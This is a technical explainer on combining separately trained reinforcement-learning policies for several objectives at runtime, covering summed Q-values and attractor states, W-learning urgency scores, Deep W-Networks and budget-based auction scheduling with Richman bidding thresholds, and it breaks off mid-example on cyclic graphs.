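# Composing separately trained policies for several objectives at runtime by bidding and arbitration

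## Why one system may have several policies competing to act

A robot that carries food to cats in a shelter can have several objectives at once, one for each request from a hungry cat. Requests come in at any time and from any place, and a request lapses if the cat wanders off before the robot arrives. The robot can walk towards only one cat at a time, so moving towards one may make it miss another. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) uses this robot as its running example. Each request gets its own controller, and the controllers bid for the right to move the robot.

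Many machines have several goals that can require different actions at the same moment. The machine can carry out only one of them. *Auction-Based Scheduling* (Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan, 2023) gives the examples of a traffic light that should keep traffic flowing and the longest wait short, and a drone that should reach its destination without entering a no-fly zone. Bidding is one way to combine separate controllers for such goals while the system runs. Other ways include adding up the controllers' scores, following the controller whose score would fall most if another chose the action, and choosing the next controller at random.

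### Values for one objective and for many

The Markov decision process is the standard model for decisions made step by step. It consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. For the cat feeder, a state lists the robot's position, the waiting cats' positions and the number of steps each request has left. The actions are moves on a grid. A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for every action. After each step the system receives a numerical reward, which in Shabadi and Mallik's version is 50 for reaching a cat and −50 for a request that expires.

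Rewards arrive at different times, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less a later one counts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the value of a state s under a policy π as the expected discounted sum of rewards from s onwards:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … | start in s, follow π ]

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the first action is a and π picks every action after that. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot is at a junction, with one cat that stays put. If turning left earns the reward of 50 at t = 10, the Q-value of left is 50 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 45.2. Turning right and coming back delays the reward to t = 12, so the Q-value of right is only slightly lower, at about 44.3. But if we change only the deadline, so that the request expires at t = 11, turning right means missing the cat, and the Q-value of right drops to about −44.8.

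A multi-objective Markov decision process has the same states, actions and transitions as an ordinary one, but a separate reward function for each objective. The value of a policy is therefore a vector with one entry per objective instead of a single number. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), this is the only difference between the two definitions of value. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) gives the definition with a discount factor. Shabadi and Mallik leave the discount factor out of theirs and end every run after a fixed number of steps. Their total return is the sum of the rewards of all objectives over the run. Runs with different outcomes can have the same total return. With two cats, for example, the total is 0 both for a run that feeds one and misses the other (50 − 50) and for a run that ends with both requests still open.

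### One policy for everything

The usual way to handle several objectives is to train or compute a single policy for all of them, called a monolithic policy. This is easy to set up if the designer is content with a weighted sum of the objectives, because the problem then has a single reward. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that such a sum may fail to capture the intended behaviour, and that the alternatives bring complications. For example, suppose the designer judges a run by whichever of two objectives does worse. A run that earns (1, 0) and then (0, 1) has a total of (1, 1), so the worse objective scores 1. Taking the minimum at each step and adding the results gives 0. The minimum therefore has to be taken over the accumulated returns, but ordinary learning methods work with step-by-step rewards.

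The size of the state space is another problem. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains that the computation standard reinforcement learning needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Shabadi and Mallik's grid has 30 × 30 = 900 cells, so a robot and one cat can be arranged in 900², or 810,000, ways. With eight cats, there are 900⁹, or about 4 × 10²⁶, arrangements, not counting deadlines. A neural network still has to learn behaviour that covers these arrangements, even though it does not list them one by one.

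Then the list of objectives changes. A policy that learned to trade off a fixed set of rewards has no place for a new one, and the straightforward remedy is to define a new combined reward and train again. This objection is easy to overstate, though. Much recent work on the monolithic side deals with preferences that shift over time: *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should move fast when energy is plentiful and carefully when it is scarce, and aims at policies that cover many such trade-offs. Methods of this kind absorb a change in the weights. They do not obviously absorb an objective that was absent from training. (The literature's vocabulary can mislead on this point. "Multi-policy" methods, as *TREX* (2026) describes them, learn one policy per trade-off, and each of those policies still serves all the objectives.)

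### One policy per objective

The modular approach gives each objective a local policy that proposes an action for the whole system, and an arbitration rule turns the proposals into one executed action. An agent with several needs has only one body, so conflicts between those needs must be resolved before it moves. According to *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022), modular and monolithic agents differ in when this happens. A monolithic agent's conflicts are resolved in the reward, before learning starts, while a modular agent's remain unresolved until it acts.

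Avni, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives*, claim several advantages for the modular design. Different people can build the policies in parallel, on separate processors or at separate companies. When one objective changes, only its own policy has to change. Designers can add objectives as they think of them, including after deployment, as with a software patch. Shabadi and Mallik add that an observer can always see which policy is in control, and so which cat the robot is after, which helps explain failures. Their objectives are also all of one kind, so the system can handle a new cat without new training by loading another copy of the same policy and assigning it to that cat.

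Most of these are advantages for the designer, and they hold even if the combined behaviour is poor. A designer can always replace one policy without changing the others, but whether the others still reach their goals depends on the arbitration rule and on what their designers assumed about the policy that was replaced.

Dulberg and colleagues tested whether separation also helps learning. In their task, an agent moved around a grid with four resources. It had four internal levels, comparable to an animal's water and sugar, and each fell steadily unless the agent stood where the matching resource was rich. Each level had a target of 5. The monolithic agent was one deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, rewarded for reducing the combined deviation from all four targets. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each rewarded for one level, and chose its action by summing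 their Q-values. Both agents received the same input and had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million.

The monolithic agent needed a long initial phase of random moves to do well. The modular agent matched or beat its best results with practically no such phase, presumably because each network experienced the places where the other three took it. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value neither agent had met before. The modular agent kept the remaining levels steady, while the monolithic agent lost control of them and showed no clear recovery. Fixing a level is close to removing an objective, so this result is the more interesting of the two for a system whose objectives come and go. However, it comes from one toy world and a discount factor of 0.5, which makes a reward five steps away count for about 3 per cent of an immediate one. (The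 researchers had tuned that factor for the monolithic agent, so it did not favour the modular one.) Four years later, separate policies also outperformed a single one in Shabadi and Mallik's experiments on the cat feeder and two Atari games.

### Objectives that a run meets or fails

Rewards allow partial success. Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of systems mathematically, mostly work with objectives that a run either meets or fails. They draw the system as a finite graph, with a vertex for each state and an edge for each possible move, and a run is an infinite path through it. Four kinds of objective matter most:

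- **Reachability:** the path visits a target vertex at least once. The robot gets to the cat.
- **Safety:** the path never leaves a set of safe vertices. The robot never rolls down the stairs.
- **Büchi:** the path visits target vertices infinitely often. The robot keeps returning to its charger, however long it runs.
- **Co-Büchi:** the path visits bad vertices only finitely often, so that from some point on it stays among good ones. The robot eventually parks in its dock and remains there.

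A robot that shuttles forever between a charger and a gate meets the Büchi objectives for both places but fails the co-Büchi objective of settling at the charger. Büchi and co-Büchi objectives are special cases of parity objectives. A parity objective assigns each vertex a whole number, called its colour, and is met when the largest colour the path visits infinitely often is even. A Büchi objective gives its targets colour 2 and all other vertices colour 1, while a co-Büchi objective gives bad vertices colour 1 and good ones colour 0. All the objectives in this family are ω-regular.

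Safety and Büchi objectives also differ in when a failure can be detected. A path violates a safety objective at the first unsafe vertex, and nothing later can repair it. As long as a target remains within reach, no finite part of a path can show that a Büchi objective has failed, because the path may still make the required visits. An arbitration rule can therefore neglect a Büchi objective for a long time, whereas one wrong action can permanently violate a safety objective.

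The system has to meet all such objectives on the same path, either with certainty or almost surely (with probability 1), rather than maximise a total.

### Equilibrium between policies

If each local policy pursues its own objective, the best choice for one depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per participant, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own policy. For example, two people walking towards each other in a corridor pass if both keep right or both keep left, and collide otherwise. Each of these two arrangements is an equilibrium, because a person who switches sides alone causes a collision.

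Now suppose that passing on the left is quicker for both. Both passing on the right is still an equilibrium, but a worse one. So proving that local policies have reached an equilibrium does not by itself show that the total return is high.

### What "independent" means

Authors who build modular systems like to call their policies independent, and they use the word for different properties.

Policies are trained separately when no information about one is used to make another. In the strictest version of *Auction-Based Scheduling*, Avni and colleagues compute each policy to reach its objective against any opponent whose budget leaves the policy enough to bid with, so two companies could each deliver a policy without communicating. Shabadi and Mallik instead train all local policies at once, against each other, with one shared set of network weights. Dulberg and colleagues fall in between,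 because their modules had separate rewards but learned from the same run, where each module's choices affected what the others experienced.

Policies execute apart when each works out its proposal at runtime without consulting the others, and they can do this even if they were trained together. Researchers on teams of learning agents call this centralised training for decentralised execution, and *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes it as the most common arrangement in that field. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists what agents may share during training, including network parameters, one another's policies or a joint estimate of value, as long as they don't need these during execution. In *Decoupled Planning*, by Avni and colleagues, the policies don't need to exchange information at runtime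 for Büchi objectives, but for safety objectives they must announce at every step which actions they consider safe.

A policy is usually called "selfish" if it is indifferent to other objectives, meaning that their success or failure does not affect its own reward. A selfish policy can still use information about those objectives. Each of Shabadi and Mallik's policies takes all active requests as input, and if two cats sit close together, their policies have little reason to outbid each other, since the robot will pass both cats anyway. But policies that take in every request lose the exponential saving from looking at one cat at a time, and separate companies cannot design policies in parallel if those policies have to be trained together.

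### Bidding for one body

Robotics has a much older tradition of using auctions for a different problem, dividing tasks among several robots. *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Dias, Zlot and colleagues, 2005) surveys systems in which robots trade tasks and resources for virtual money. An operator can submit a new task during the mission, and the team auctions it when it arrives. *Market Approaches to the Multi-Robot Task Allocation Problem* (Quinton, Grand and Lesire, 2023) lists patrolling, exploration, and pick-up and delivery among the uses.

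*Auction-Based Task Allocation with Energy-Conscientious Trajectory Optimization for AMR Fleets* (Li, Bakshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example, using simulated fleets of 2 to 20 factory robots. For each transport task, every robot estimates the energy it would use driving empty to the pick-up point and loaded to the drop-off point. The robot with the lowest estimate wins the task and adds it to its schedule. If a robot breaks down, the others bid for the tasks it had not started.

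A robot that loses such an auction can do something else because it moves independently. When policies bid for control of a shared body, the winner's actions move the body for all of them, which may take it away from a losing policy's target or, by chance, towards it. The prize also differs, because the highest bidder wins the right to act for one or a few steps, after which the policies bid again.

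The bids also measure different things. Li and colleagues' robots all bid in units of energy, which an engineer can check against a more exact model. When Li and colleagues did this, their quick formula had an average error of 15.7 per cent, which reduced the accuracy of the ranking of bids to 87 per cent. A local policy's bid reflects the expected gain in reward from having control, on a scale its designer chose. If one designer sets the reward for a cat at 50 and another sets it at 500, the second policy may bid ten times as much for a cat that is no hungrier.

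## Choosing actions by summed values or by the policy with most to lose

If the local policies have learned Q-values, the arbitration rule can use those instead of bids. It can add up the Q-values for each action and choose the action with the highest total, or it can find the policy with most to lose and take the action that policy prefers.

### Adding up the Q-values

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explored a design that repeats four operations at every step:

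1. Each local policy reports a Q-value for every action, based on its own reward function.
2. A central arbiter adds up the Q-values for each action.
3. The system carries out the action with the largest sum.
4. Each policy observes the result, receives its own reward and updates its own Q-values.

Suppose the cat feeder has two requests. The policy for one cat assigns values of 45 to left and 30 to right, while the policy for the other assigns 20 to left and 40 to right. The sums are 65 for left and 70 for right, so the robot turns right.

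Adding is the natural choice if the designer cares about the total return, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Let π be whatever policy actually controls the system, and let all objectives share one discount factor. Then the value of an action for the total return is exactly

Q^π(s, a) = Q₁^π(s, a) + Q₂^π(s, a) + … + Qₙ^π(s, a)

The equation holds only if every term on the right refers to the same π. Each local policy must therefore output the return for its objective under the combined system, not the return if that local policy chose every action.

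### Why the agent may never move

Two standard learning methods differ on this point. After an action brings the system from s to s′, both move the old estimate of Q_i(s, a) towards a target made of the reward just received and the discounted value of what comes next:

- **Q-learning:** r_i + γ·max_b Q_i(s′, b)
- **Sarsa:** r_i + γ·Q_i(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the system really takes in s′

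Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while another is in control. Here it computes each objective's values as if that objective's own policy chose every later action. Sarsa is on-policy, so it computes those values based on the actions the whole system actually takes.

Now put an agent between two goals, one step to the left and one step to the right. Each goal is worth 1 to its own policy and nothing to the other, reaching either one ends the run, and γ is 0.9. The agent can also stay where it is. With Q-learning, the values are:

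| | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 (left goal) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy 2 (right goal) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

Policy 1's value for staying is 0.9 because, if it had control at the next step, it would go left and collect 1. Policy 2's value is 0.9 for the same reason. They cannot both have control at the next step, but the arbiter adds the two values. The agent stays, and because its state and the values are then unchanged, it never moves.

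Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this example in general form and called such a state an attractor. If the goals are worth r₁ and r₂, staying scores γ(r₁ + r₂), and the agent is stuck whenever that is more than the larger reward. With equal rewards this happens when the discount factor γ is above 0.5, and with rewards of 3 and 1 when it is above 0.75. Choosing at random between tied actions would not help, because staying has the highest score.

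Summed Q-learning values overrate states in which the objectives conflict, because each policy's update assumes that its own preferred action will be taken next. At the next state s′, the summed updates use Σ_i max_b Q_i(s′, b), but the system can take only one action, so the best it can do is max_b Σ_i Q_i(s′, b). The sum of the maxima is never smaller than this, and it is larger whenever the policies prefer different actions.

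This can happen even when reaching a goal does not end the run. In another example by Laroche and colleagues, an agent has a wall to its south and three fruits, each two steps away, to the north, east and west. Walking into the wall leaves all three fruits two steps away and scores 3γ², which is 2.43 at γ = 0.9. Walking towards one fruit leaves it one step away and the other two three steps away, which scores γ + 2γ³, or 2.36. So the agent keeps walking into the wall.

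Laroche and colleagues proved that a problem has no attractors if no action is ever worse for any objective than losing a turn. This can be true when a system schedules jobs that only ever make progress, but it is false for navigation, where a step towards one target is often a step away from another. In deterministic problems where every move can be undone and no reward is negative, a discount factor of at most 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of actions, also prevents attractors. With four directions, the limit is one third, and a reward nine steps away then counts for about one twenty-thousandth of an immediate one.

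The modular agent tested by Dulberg and colleagues also summed off-policy values. At their discount factor of 0.5, staying and moving have equal summed values in the two-goal example, so their good results may not carry over to tasks that need more foresight.

### How on-policy values repair the sum

Suppose the agent between the two goals switches to Sarsa, starting from the faulty values in the table, and each new target replaces the old estimate. The agent stays, and its next action is to stay again. Both policies' values for staying become 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the sum drops from 1.8 to 1.62. Each further round of waiting multiplies the sum by 0.9. After six rounds it is 0.96, less than the 1 for moving, and the agent leaves.

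Suppose the agent now always goes left from this state. If it tries staying once more, policy 1's value for staying becomes 0.9, because the agent reaches the left goal one step later, and policy 2's becomes 0, because the agent never reaches the right goal. Staying now scores 0.9 in total and moving scores 1, so the agent keeps moving.

Russell and Zimdars showed that the result is globally optimal if every local policy learns its values with Sarsa, whereas local Q-learning leads to suboptimal behaviour.

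On-policy values fix this problem, but they can't be learned separately because they depend on the particular combination of objectives. Policy 2's value for staying fell to 0 because policy 1's goal won the tie, and nobody could have computed that number from policy 2's objective alone. If a designer replaces or removes one policy, the values of all the others have to be learned again. Two companies working apart can deliver only the off-policy values that cause the agent to get stuck.

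### Three assumptions about who acts next

Laroche and colleagues treated the choice between Q-learning and Sarsa as part of the wider question of what to assume about later actions when estimating a local policy's values. They compared three answers.

*Egocentric* values assume that the local policy will choose all later actions, as in Q-learning. *Agnostic* values assume that every later action is random. For the agent between two goals, agnostic values give staying a value of 0.43 under each policy, so the sum is 0.86 and the agent moves. Agnostic values cannot produce attractors, but they make the system too cautious near danger. For example, a robot will not cross a bridge if its values assume that its later steps are random.

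*Empathic* values assume that the arbiter will choose, by taking the action with the largest sum. This is close to Sarsa, except that it ignores the occasional exploratory action. The proof that it works is short. Let a* be the action with the largest sum in s′. Every policy uses the same a*, so adding their equations gives

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ·Σ_i Q_i(s′, a*) ] = E[ r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b) ]

where Q and r without a subscript are the sums over all objectives. This is the equation that defines the optimal values of the whole problem.

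But each policy has to predict a*, which requires observing the full state. A policy that observes only its own fruit cannot predict how the other fruits will affect the agent's direction. Laroche and colleagues give no guarantee for that case, although it is where splitting the problem saves the most computation.

They tested all three assumptions in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with 76 positions, up to 75 fruits and two randomly moving ghosts. The reward was 1 for eating a fruit and −10 for touching a ghost. Each possible fruit position had its own local policy, whose only inputs were the agent's position and whether that fruit was still there. With γ = 0.9, the egocentric agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. It did barely better than a simple linear learner. The agnostic agent rarely finished the fruit. The empathic agent came close to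 the best possible score, though it had trouble with the last few fruits.

An egocentric agent with γ = 0.4 did just as well, and tended to finish about 20 turns sooner. Heading for the nearest fruit is nearly optimal in this maze, so short-sightedness does little harm. But the agent was sensitive to noise, because at γ = 0.4 the value of a distant fruit is so small that random noise in the rewards hides it. The empathic agent scored higher even when its noise had a hundred times the variance.

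Egocentric values are still useful in practice. Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks to copy the correct values from only 1,000 examples on a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits. Although the true values for the whole problem lead in theory to much better decisions than summed egocentric ones, the networks learned the egocentric values far more easily. This is because an egocentric value depends only on the distance to each fruit, while the true value depends on the best order for visiting all of them.

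### Ten boats and one stock of fish

Russell and Zimdars used fishery management as one of their test problems. Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, later built a similar problem with the same reward definition. Ten boats fish in ten regions. Each season, a commissioner, acting as the arbiter, allows each boat to catch 10, 30, 50 or 100 per cent of the fish in its region. The remaining fish breed, and the next generation spreads evenly across the regions. A boat's reward is its catch minus a cost that grows with the square of its permitted share. The run ends after 100 seasons, or earlier if the stock collapses.

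There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of permits, too many for an ordinary deep Q-network to list. Bouton and colleagues therefore trained one network on a fishery with a single boat, copied it ten times and summed the values. They compared this with fixed permits and with two methods that learned from the whole fishery:

| Commissioner's rule | Average score over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Every boat always catches 10% | 8.47 |
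| Every boat always catches 30% | 12.47 |
| Summed single-boat values | 12.62 |
| One network per boat, trained on the fleet's total reward | 13.7 |
| Summed single-boat values plus a learned correction | 13.9 |

Fixed permits of 50 or 100 per cent destroyed the stock, as did random permits. The growth model predicts this because the stock can grow by at most 65 per cent in a season, so a fleet that always catches more than about 40 per cent will run out of fish. Summing avoided the collapse but barely beat the fixed permit of 30 per cent.

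The sum could hardly do better, because there were no trade-offs between boats. Each boat's Q-value depended only on its own permit and region, so the largest total gave every boat the permit with the highest value for that boat. In the cat feeder, unlike the fishery, one action affects all objectives.

The correction is a small network for each boat that takes the stock in all ten regions as input and learns the difference between the single-boat values and the true ones. It raised the score by about 10 per cent. The single-boat network used 100,000 training samples and the correction another 60,000, which matched the total budget of the other method that used the whole fishery. Bouton and colleagues do not guarantee that the correction converges, and because it learns from a particular fleet, it is not a separately trained part.

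Kropotov (2020) explored a similar mixture in *Using Reinforcement Learning and Task Decomposition for Learning to Play Doom*, training modules for tasks such as combat and navigation separately and then together. The agent played a simplified version of the game reasonably well but not perfectly.

Later papers use split values to understand a single agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* compares actions by type of reward to explain why an agent prefers one of them. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* builds the same kind of split into a broad class of newer learning algorithms to help designers find out why training fails.

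### Measuring what a policy stands to lose

In *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995), each policy proposes a single action instead of reporting values for every action. It submits the action with a number W, its urgency score for the current state, and the robot carries out the proposal with the highest W.

He illustrated the idea with a foraging robot. One policy always proposes going to the nest, with a score of 9. Another proposes going to the food, with a score of 10 when the robot is carrying nothing and 5 when it has food. The robot therefore fetches food and brings it to the nest, although neither policy contains a plan for doing both.

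A policy's score should measure how much it loses when its actual rivals take control, which it can learn from experience. The Q-value of its proposed action is a poor score, since it may be high in a state where every other action is just as good. Humphrys also considered the gap between a policy's best and worst actions. This is better, but it assumes that losing control leads to the worst action. If a rival proposes the same action, or one nearly as good, the policy loses little.

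Suppose policy i proposes a_i in state s, but the robot obeys policy k instead. The derivation takes three steps:

1. If the robot had obeyed policy i, its objective would have expected a return of Q_i(s, a_i).
2. The robot in fact moved to s′, and objective i received r_i. The most it can expect from there is max_b Q_i(s′, b), so the return is now r_i + γ·max_b Q_i(s′, b).
3. The difference is the loss. A single loss may be due to chance, so the score is a running average, with a learning rate α that shrinks from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on:

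W_i(s) ← (1 − α)·W_i(s) + α·[ Q_i(s, a_i) − (r_i + γ·max_b Q_i(s′, b)) ]

Once the Q-values are accurate and k keeps winning, the score settles at Q_i(s, a_i) − Q_i(s, a_k), the value policy i assigns to its own proposal minus the value it assigns to the winner's. Humphrys delays learning W until the Q-values have had time to form, because early losses would be meaningless.

At the junction from the introduction to Q-values, for example, turning left was worth 45.2 and turning right 44.3 for a cat that stays put. If a rival turns the robot right, the cat's policy learns a score of 0.9, the difference between the two values. For a cat whose request expires at t = 11, turning right was worth −44.8, so the score is 90.

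The policy in control does not update its score. It got what it proposed, so its expected loss is zero, and averaging in those zeros would pull its score down until another policy overtook it. The new winner's score would then fall in the same way, and control would pass back and forth forever. Humphrys instead leaves the winner's score alone while the losers' scores adjust. If one of them rises above the winner's, that policy takes over. Every takeover needs a larger loss than the one before, and there are at most n² different losses between n policies, so the contest in each state must end. (He calls this a sketch of a proof, since random samples can cause temporary takeovers.)

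Which policy wins can depend on which one starts in control. Humphrys gives an example with three policies, in which policy 1 loses 3 when policy 2 is obeyed, policy 2 loses 9 when policy 3 is obeyed, and no other combination causes a loss. If policy 2 starts in control, policy 1 learns a score of 3 and takes over for good. If policy 3 starts in control, policy 2 learns a score of 9 and takes over, and policy 1's loss of 3 is never enough to displace it. Obeying policy 1 would have caused no loss, so W-learning can settle on a worse outcome when a better one is available.

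The update also contains the same maximum as Q-learning, so the score measures the drop in expected return from losing one step and then having full control, even if the same rival wins the next ten steps. For the patient cat at the junction, walking ten steps the wrong way and ten steps back would reduce the expected return by 8.2, but the score there is only 0.9.

Frequent switching between policies is another risk. Humphrys discusses an example from Marvin Minsky in which an animal finds food only in the north and water only in the south. It walks north and eats until thirst becomes the stronger need, then heads south long before it is full, and is starving again by the time it reaches the water. One remedy is to guarantee each policy a minimum time in control. Humphrys preferred to rely on the scores, which should be higher when water is in sight than when it is a long walk away.

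### Deep W-Networks

The original method stores a score for every state in a table, which is impossible for large problems. Deep W-Networks give each policy two neural networks, one for its Q-values and one for its urgency scores. Each network has its own memory of past experience, and the score networks start learning later. Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic (2024), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to a web server after earlier work had tried it only on standard benchmark problems. (The update they print begins with the Q-value of the executed action, where Humphrys has the policy's own proposal. Taken literally, that would make every score average out at zero, so it is presumably a misprint.)

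The server could switch between 42 configurations while running. One policy aimed for short response times and the other for low cost. Rosero and colleagues generated the costs at random and added cases in which the cheap configurations were slow. They compared the method with two learners that optimised the sum of both objectives. One was a single deep Q-network, and the other was a simple rule that nearly always repeated the best configuration found so far. The table gives averages over the last hundred steps, and lower numbers are better. The last column is the sum of the other two.

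| Method | Response time | Cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep W-Network | 0.236 ± 0.120 | 0.168 ± 0.142 | 0.404 |
| Single deep Q-network | 0.248 ± 0.041 | 0.139 ± 0.019 | 0.387 |
| Repeat the best | 0.252 ± 0.055 | 0.119 ± 0.000 | 0.371 |

Rosero and colleagues emphasise the better response time, but note that the differences are within the range of uncertainty. The Deep W-Network comes last on the sum, though the sum is only a rough guide to the reward used in training, which added an extra penalty for any value above 0.5. The spread is large because the Deep W-Network kept alternating between configurations with different trade-offs, while the single-reward learners mostly kept to one configuration that was fairly good on both counts.

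Shabadi and Mallik name W-learning and Deep W-Networks as the earlier methods closest to their own. In their system, a policy learns its bid together with its action, so it does not need separate Q-values and urgency scores.

### The action that nobody proposes

The difference between summing and obeying is easiest to see with two policies and three actions:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
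| Policy 1 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Policy 2 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 14 |

Summing picks C, which has a total value of 14. In W-learning, policy 1 proposes A and policy 2 proposes B. Each loses 10 if the other wins, so both score 10, and the total value is 10 whichever wins. More training cannot improve this, because neither policy proposes C. Humphrys observed in a later paper that Q-values show which actions a policy can compromise on, but W-learning uses them to measure losses, not to look for a compromise.

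Suppose there are two policies, and each one's score measures what it would lose by obeying the other. Policy 1's score is then larger exactly when its proposal has the larger sum, so W-learning picks the proposal with the larger sum. Summing picks the same action unless a third action, such as C, has a larger sum than both proposals.

With three policies this is no longer true. Suppose one cat's policy would lose 10 if the robot turned right, and two other cats' policies would each lose 6 if it turned left. The total loss is 10 for turning right and 12 for turning left, so summing sends the robot right. W-learning compares 10 with 6 and sends it left. Because W-learning compares individual losses instead of adding them, several objectives with moderate losses cannot jointly outweigh a single objective with a large one.

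But the table above has the same form as the one for the agent that never moved, where the values were (1, 0, 0.9) and (0, 1, 0.9) and the third action also had the largest sum. The third action is a real compromise in the table above. For the agent that never moved, it only appears to be one, because each policy's values assume that the policy will have control at the next step. The arbiter receives only the values, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Replacing the sum with the minimum, which Bouton and colleagues describe as a more cautious way to avoid collisions, would not help, since it also picks the third action in both tables. W-learning misses the real compromise but avoids the false one, because neither policy proposes staying put.

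*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) replaced both rules with an arbiter that learns which policy to follow. In the test, a rabbit on a 5 × 5 grid had to find food and avoid a wolf. The arbiter received its own reward for the rabbit's overall success and learned to follow the wolf-avoiding policy when the wolf was near and the food-finding policy otherwise. It scored about as well as summing Sarsa values. Making one policy's rewards ten times as large lowered the score for summing but not for the arbiter. The comparison somewhat favoured the arbiter, because its reward was also the measure of success.

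This arbiter still follows one policy at a time, so it would also fail to choose action C. Someone must also write a reward for the whole system. Humphrys had already objected to an earlier design of this kind because such a reward can be as hard to write as one for a monolithic policy. If the arbiter needs the full state as input, its value table is smaller than a monolithic learner's only to the extent that there are fewer policies than actions. In the rabbit's world, with two policies and four actions, the table is half the size.

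## Bidding for each action from a fixed budget

Under both summing and W-learning, a policy with larger rewards has more influence at every step without giving anything up. In *Auction-Based Scheduling*, Avni and colleagues make policies pay for control from a limited budget. A policy that spends most of its budget on one action has little left for the next, so it has to save its high bids for the steps that matter most.

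Their method is for objectives that a run either meets or fails, and it combines two policies on a finite graph. (Avni and Murra (2026), in *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity*, have since made a start on auctions with more bidders.)

### Two tenders and one unit of money

Each objective gets a tender, which has three parts:

- **An action policy** chooses the next vertex.
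- **A bidding policy** chooses a bid, based on the current vertex and the money the tender has left. The bid cannot be higher than that amount.
- **A threshold budget** is the smallest share of the total money above which the tender can guarantee its objective against any opponent.

The two tenders share a total budget of 1. Before the run starts, each must receive more than its threshold budget. This is possible only if the two thresholds sum to less than 1, in which case Avni and colleagues call the tenders compatible. At every step, both tenders bid at the same time. The higher bidder chooses the next vertex and pays its bid to the other tender.

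The winner of each auction pays the loser, so the total always remains 1. A tender that keeps losing gains money from its rival until the rival can no longer outbid it. The money can only be used for bidding and is worthless once the run ends.

This payment rule comes from David Richman, who suggested a class of bidding games in the late 1980s. In *Richman Games*, Lazarus, Loeb and colleagues worked out how to play them on finite graphs. Two players bid for the right to move a token, and each tries to bring it to a different vertex. Although only one player can win such a game and two tenders should both succeed, Avni and colleagues can still use the theory because they design each tender as if the other were an opponent trying to stop it from meeting its objective.

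### Deriving the threshold and the bid

A tender that has to reach a target has a threshold of 0 at the target, because it needs no more budget there. Its threshold is 1 at any vertex from which no path leads to the target, because even the whole budget would not help.

At any other vertex v, the threshold depends on the vertices that the system can move to next. Let L be the lowest threshold among these successors and H the highest. The tender has a budget B and bids b. There are two possible outcomes:

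1. The tender wins and moves to the successor with threshold L. It has B − b left, which must be more than L.
2. The tender loses. The rival has bid at least b, so the tender now has at least B + b. The rival may move to the successor with threshold H, so B + b must be more than H.

The bid therefore has to be less than B − L and more than H − B. Such a bid exists only if H − B is less than B − L, which means that B must be more than the average of L and H. This gives the threshold, and half the difference between L and H is the right bid:

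T(v) = (L + H) / 2  and  b(v) = (H − L) / 2

To check the bid, suppose the tender has slightly more than it needs, so that B = T(v) + ε. If it wins, it has L + ε left, and if it loses, it has at least H + ε. Either way, its budget exceeds the new threshold by at least ε, so the same argument applies at the next vertex.

A tender with less than T(v) cannot guarantee that the system reaches the target. The rival then has more than 1 − T(v), which is enough to keep the system from the target, by the same calculation with the roles reversed. If the tender has exactly T(v), the result depends on who wins tied bids.

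Like an urgency score, the bid is high where the next move matters a lot and zero where all successors are equally good. But it is measured as a share of the total budget, so multiplying rewards by ten doesn't change it. Lazarus and colleagues note that a player whose budget exceeds the threshold can guarantee a win even if it loses every tie and announces each bid and move in advance.

Lazarus and colleagues show that the threshold is also the probability that an opponent who plays perfectly would win if a fair coin, instead of an auction, decided who moves at each step. A threshold of 1/4, for example, corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of reaching the target in the coin-toss version.

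### When the path can go round in circles

On a graph without cycles, a designer can calculate the thresholds by working backwards from the last vertices. With cycles, the thresholds depend on each other. *Infinite-Duration Bidding Games* (Avni, Henzinger and Chonev, 2017) gives an example with four vertices, which we can picture as a corridor with a dead end, cell A, cell B and the target, in that order. From A and B, a robot can move one cell left or right, but it can never leave the dead end.

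The averaging rule gives T(A) = (1 + T(B)) / 2 and T(B) = (0 + T(A)) / 2, so T(A) = 2/3 and T(B) = 1/3. The right bid is 1/3 in both cells.

But staying above the threshold is no longer enough to reach the target. Suppose the robot is at A, the tender has 0.7, and the rival wins all ties. The rival has only 0.3, so the tender wins with its bid of 1/3 and moves the robot to B. There it bids 1/3 again. The rival also bids 1/3, wins the tie, pays the tender and moves the robot back to A. The tender has 0.7 again, and the cycle can repeat forever.

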